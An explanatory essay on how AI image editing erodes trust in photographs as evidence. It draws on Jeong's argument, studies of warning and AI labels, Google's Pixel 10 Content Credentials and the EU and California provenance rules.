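In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photo of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally near Detroit was AI-generated. Jeong pointed out in her essay that Trump could make the claim only because people were able to believe it.

The photo was unusually easy to verify. A fact-check on the website of FOX61, a Connecticut television station, traced it to a Harris campaign official and compared it with other photos and broadcasts of the same crowd. According to the fact-check, only the original metadata could confirm the photo with certainty. That overstates what ordinary metadata can prove, since anyone can rewrite it. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, in *A.I. isn't sole problem; it's the disbelief it creates*, gave a better reason for confidence. Photo agencies and several news organisations had people on the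 tarmac whose pictures matched the ones on social media.

The proof existed, but a person who preferred Trump's version could ignore it. In remarks reported by Michigan Public (2024), the law professor Rick Hasen worried about the effect on elections, saying that voters who think anything they see might be fake will distrust their own instincts about what is true.

Jeong told Marketplace about a more personal motive for dismissing real videos. Blurry phone videos of police killings had led to big protest movements because viewers believed what they saw. She imagined a future viewer reacting to such a video with "I don't want to think about this, so I'm going to assume" that AI made it. She argued that this shift from belief to doubt by default matters even if someone can prove the video is real, since a viewer who looks away never sees the proof.

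### A real leak

Jeong's other example involves a tenant rather than a photo agency. The tenant photographs a leak in the roof and asks the landlord to fix it, and the landlord replies "fake news". Jeong feared that this would become a reasonable assumption. Renters and buyers already have reason to distrust photos from landlords and sellers. Marketplace's *Think finding a house is hard?* (2025) reported that AI-generated pictures in property listings had included a staircase that didn't exist.

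If the tenant has a Pixel 10, the photo's signed Content Credentials would show that the camera app on a genuine phone took it at about the recorded time and that nobody has changed it since. This would answer the landlord's accusation, because a photo with a leak added using Reimagine would fail this check.

The signature doesn't prove that the roof leaks. The tenant could have photographed a different roof, poured water over the ceiling or taken a picture of an image on a screen. The signature may not cover the location either. Even a perfect record wouldn't establish who has to pay for the repair.

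The tenant would also have to send the original file, because a screenshot loses the record. The landlord would then have to open it in software that reads Content Credentials and understand the result, and has good reason not to bother. If the dispute reaches a housing inspector or a court, someone can look at the roof, which is much better evidence than a signature. The credentials would be most useful if the ceiling has dried out or the tenant has moved.

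Proof of origin works better when the recipient wants it. In WBUR's *Does a picture prove anything anymore?* (2025), Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, said that some insurers require customers to use an app that authenticates photos at the moment of capture. Courts can't do this, because they have to deal with whatever evidence people bring. A large property company could copy the insurers, which would help tenants with the right phone but might make it harder than before for a tenant with an old phone to get the roof fixed.

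### Whether photos were ever proof

One objection is that photographs never deserved so much trust. Pixel Envy's *Fake It 'Til You Fake It*, published about the Pixel 8 a year before Jeong's essay, makes this case most fully. Edouard Baldus was already merging several exposures into one picture in 1851. The post also tests The Verge's complaint that edits like Google's used to need Photoshop skills and hours of work. Removing a trampoline from a picture of a slam dunk took about ten seconds with a Photoshop tool from 2010. The post argues that viewers have always had to rely on the photographer and the publisher, and that if a friend uses such a picture to lie about their basketball skills, the breach of trust comes from the lie and not from the software.

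*What the Photoshop Panic Should Have Taught Us About AI* (Barrie, 2025) gives two later examples. National Geographic moved the pyramids of Giza closer together for a 1982 cover, and a composite photo of John Kerry and Jane Fonda sharing a stage fooled commentators during the 2004 presidential campaign.

Jeong had anticipated this objection. She agreed that people had faked photos before, but replied that fakes used to be exceptions because good ones took skill. Isaac Reynolds, the Google product manager whose Wired interview Jeong had cited, pointed out that someone had removed a thumb from Dorothea Lange's 1930s photograph of a migrant mother. Farid made the same reply as Jeong on WBUR, saying that few people could do that kind of work and none of them could send the result around the world instantly.

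The trampoline shows that some fakes were already easy by 2010. But removing an object from a plain background is much simpler than adding a believable car crash, and far fewer people owned Photoshop then than carry a phone now. Pixel Envy largely accepted Jeong's view in 2024, writing that its earlier history did not settle the matter because something that has always been possible differs from something that is increasingly simple. The post then describes a photo of a rose growing through pavement, which the blogger had been certain was a Photoshop job until he found it in the photography section of an old contest site. He had made roughly the same mistake as Jeong's landlord, who dismisses the tenant's photo as fake.

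Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the number of fakes matters. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles but attributed them to either a person or an AI. The AI attribution reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. These were written profiles, so the result may not apply to photos.

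People are poor at sorting such a mixture by eye. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to classify deliberately difficult pictures as real or AI-generated, and they were right 54% of the time. When looking harder doesn't help, people have to rely on the source or on their default assumption.

The objection is right that trust in a photo is mostly trust in whoever vouches for it, which is why the Harris photo survived scrutiny. Such trust doesn't help the tenant much, because only the tenant is vouching for the leak and the landlord has decided not to believe them. Reynolds also told WBUR that people should always be sceptical of images, whoever publishes them, which is uncomfortably close to recommending the default distrust Jeong fears.

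### Labelling fakes

A company that wants to preserve trust in photos can mark the fakes or certify the real ones. Marking the fakes changes how people see unmarked photos, though it seems like the more natural choice.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false news headlines can make people more willing to share false headlines without warnings. In two online experiments, they showed 6,739 Americans true and false headlines in the style of Facebook posts, and some participants saw warnings on some of the false ones. According to MIT News, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false stories. Those who saw warnings were willing to share only 16.1% of the marked false stories, but 36.2% of the unmarked ones. They seemed to assume that a fact-checker had looked at the unmarked stories and found nothing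 wrong.

Trusting unlabelled photos more is partly sensible. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photos are fake and a platform labels 60 of the fakes. Of the 940 unlabelled photos, 40 are fake, so the share of fakes has fallen from 10% to about 4%, and an unlabelled photo is more likely to be real than before. But people also trust the remaining fakes more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* notes in its review of this research that explaining the labelling policy to participants doesn't remove the effect.

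AI labels on pictures have a similar problem. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels modestly reduced belief in a post's main claim, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. But all of its pictures were misleading and AI-generated, so it couldn't test how labels affect other kinds of pictures.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). Each person judged 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had AI images, half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

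Participants recognised a false claim illustrated with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But those who saw labels treated them as a judgement of whether the claim was true, so they were more likely to reject true claims illustrated with AI images and to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs.

The researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall, with

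d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here H is the share of true claims a person accepted, FA is the share of false claims they accepted, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A person who can't tell true claims from false ones scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This difference is tiny and barely significant, so it's weak evidence that labels did harm overall, but there was no sign of the improvement lawmakers hope for.

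A smaller result is more directly relevant to Jeong's argument. In the group with perfect labels, 67.3% of people said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there were none. Höltervennhoff and colleagues admit that the question was leading, but many of these people had probably decided that real photos were fake.

### Certifying real photos

Google used the implied truth effect to defend its design for the Pixel 10. It argued that if companies label only synthetic pictures, people will wrongly believe that everything else is free of AI. The phone therefore attaches Content Credentials to every photo, and Google proposes to divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it.

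Pennycook's team had tested something similar by putting "Verified" tags on some of the true headlines. The implied truth effect disappeared because an unmarked story no longer looked like one that had passed a check, and people would share only 26.9% of the unmarked false stories.

This only partly supports Google. The "Verified" tags meant that a story was true, whereas Google's notice means that a camera took the picture. If people treat an AI label as a judgment on whether a claim is true, they will probably treat a camera label the same way, and certification would then help a liar who puts a false caption on a real photo.

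Certification also lowers trust in photos without credentials. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 photos are fake, and that none of the fakes has credentials. If no real photo has them either, 10% of the photos without credentials are fake. If half of the real photos have them, the figure rises to 18%, and if 90% do, it rises to 53%. The number of fakes is the same in each case, but in the last it is reasonable to presume that a photo without credentials is fake. For everyone outside the system, successful certification would then bring about the default Jeong feared.

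*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) accepts this imbalance and recommends using provenance first where authenticity matters most, such as in official announcements, election information and legal evidence. That is sensible for newsrooms and election offices, but it leaves the tenant in what the paper calls the "unauthenticated 'background' of the internet".

Some people will choose not to use the system. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 report from an American research group, objects that the standard can carry a creator's identity and precise location, and that many photographers don't want to share either. People can redact some of this information, but not the record of edits, and redacting leaves a trace. C2PA recommends making the system opt-in, but it can't force companies to do so. It also acknowledges, in its own assessment of possible harms,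 that governments could misuse the system.

The report also found that a missing or unrecognised signature can make a picture seem less trustworthy. An election researcher who had used Content Credentials on an observation mission said warnings about "unknown" origin would confuse people and cause distrust. One camera maker planned to offer the feature only to selected media outlets, through a separate licence.

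Google's design deals with part of this. It uses a new key for each image and issues certificates without requiring a user account, and Google says it doesn't log IP addresses that could identify the owner. These are serious protections for someone who photographs a protest, although the last depends on Google keeping its word. They don't help someone who removes the credentials to be safe, or whose phone never added any, and then finds that nobody believes the photo.

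### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far focused more on labelling fakes, but California will soon require certification too. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, originally covered only AI providers. AB 853 amended it in October 2025 to add platforms and camera makers and to move the start date from January to August 2026. Article 50 of the AI Act contains the relevant EU rules.

| Who | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act, as amended by AB 853 |
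|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Mark synthetic output in a machine-readable, detectable form, from 2 August 2026 | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a free detection tool, from 2 August 2026 |
| Platforms | No duty under this article | Detect and display standard provenance data, and don't knowingly strip it, from 1 January 2027 |
| Camera makers | No duty under this article | Offer a hidden disclosure in captured photos and switch it on by default, for devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 |

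In May 2026, the EU's institutions agreed that AI tools on the market before August would have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The rule exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material. Adding a pothole to a photo substantially alters it, so Reimagine should have to mark the edited photo.

Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose it, and the Act defines deepfakes to include objects and places as well as people. But this duty doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so someone who sends the city a fake photo of a pothole may be committing fraud, but Article 50 doesn't require them to label it.

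Johnson and later testers found that labels have mostly failed to reach viewers after a photo is uploaded, and California's rule for platforms addresses that weakness. It covers social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users. The camera rule is riskier because it should make signed photos common within a few years of 2028, while millions of people still have older phones. Photos from those phones will look more suspicious as a result.

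### What Jeong proposed

Jeong proposed conversation rather than a label or a law. When Marketplace asked how people could get ready, she said they should start talking frankly, in everyday life, about how the meaning of photography is changing. She wanted people to accept that photographs "simply are not what they used to be", but she said a knee-jerk cry of "fake" isn't helpful.

This sounds minor next to a security chip, and Jeong didn't explain how such conversations would start. Barrie, who teaches photography, offers a more practical version of the idea. He thinks schools should teach students to question images in civics and other ordinary classes, not only in art. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggests that such lessons should do more than encourage doubt. Its participants were already more likely to reject true claims than to accept false ones, although the researchers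 had asked them to look for falsehoods.

Jeong's proposal addresses a part of the problem that Content Credentials can't, which is whether anyone bothers to check. A landlord who considers "fake news" a lazy excuse, and expects the neighbours to agree, may go and look at the roof. The proposal would have less effect on Trump, who stood to gain from calling the crowd fake whether or not anyone checked.
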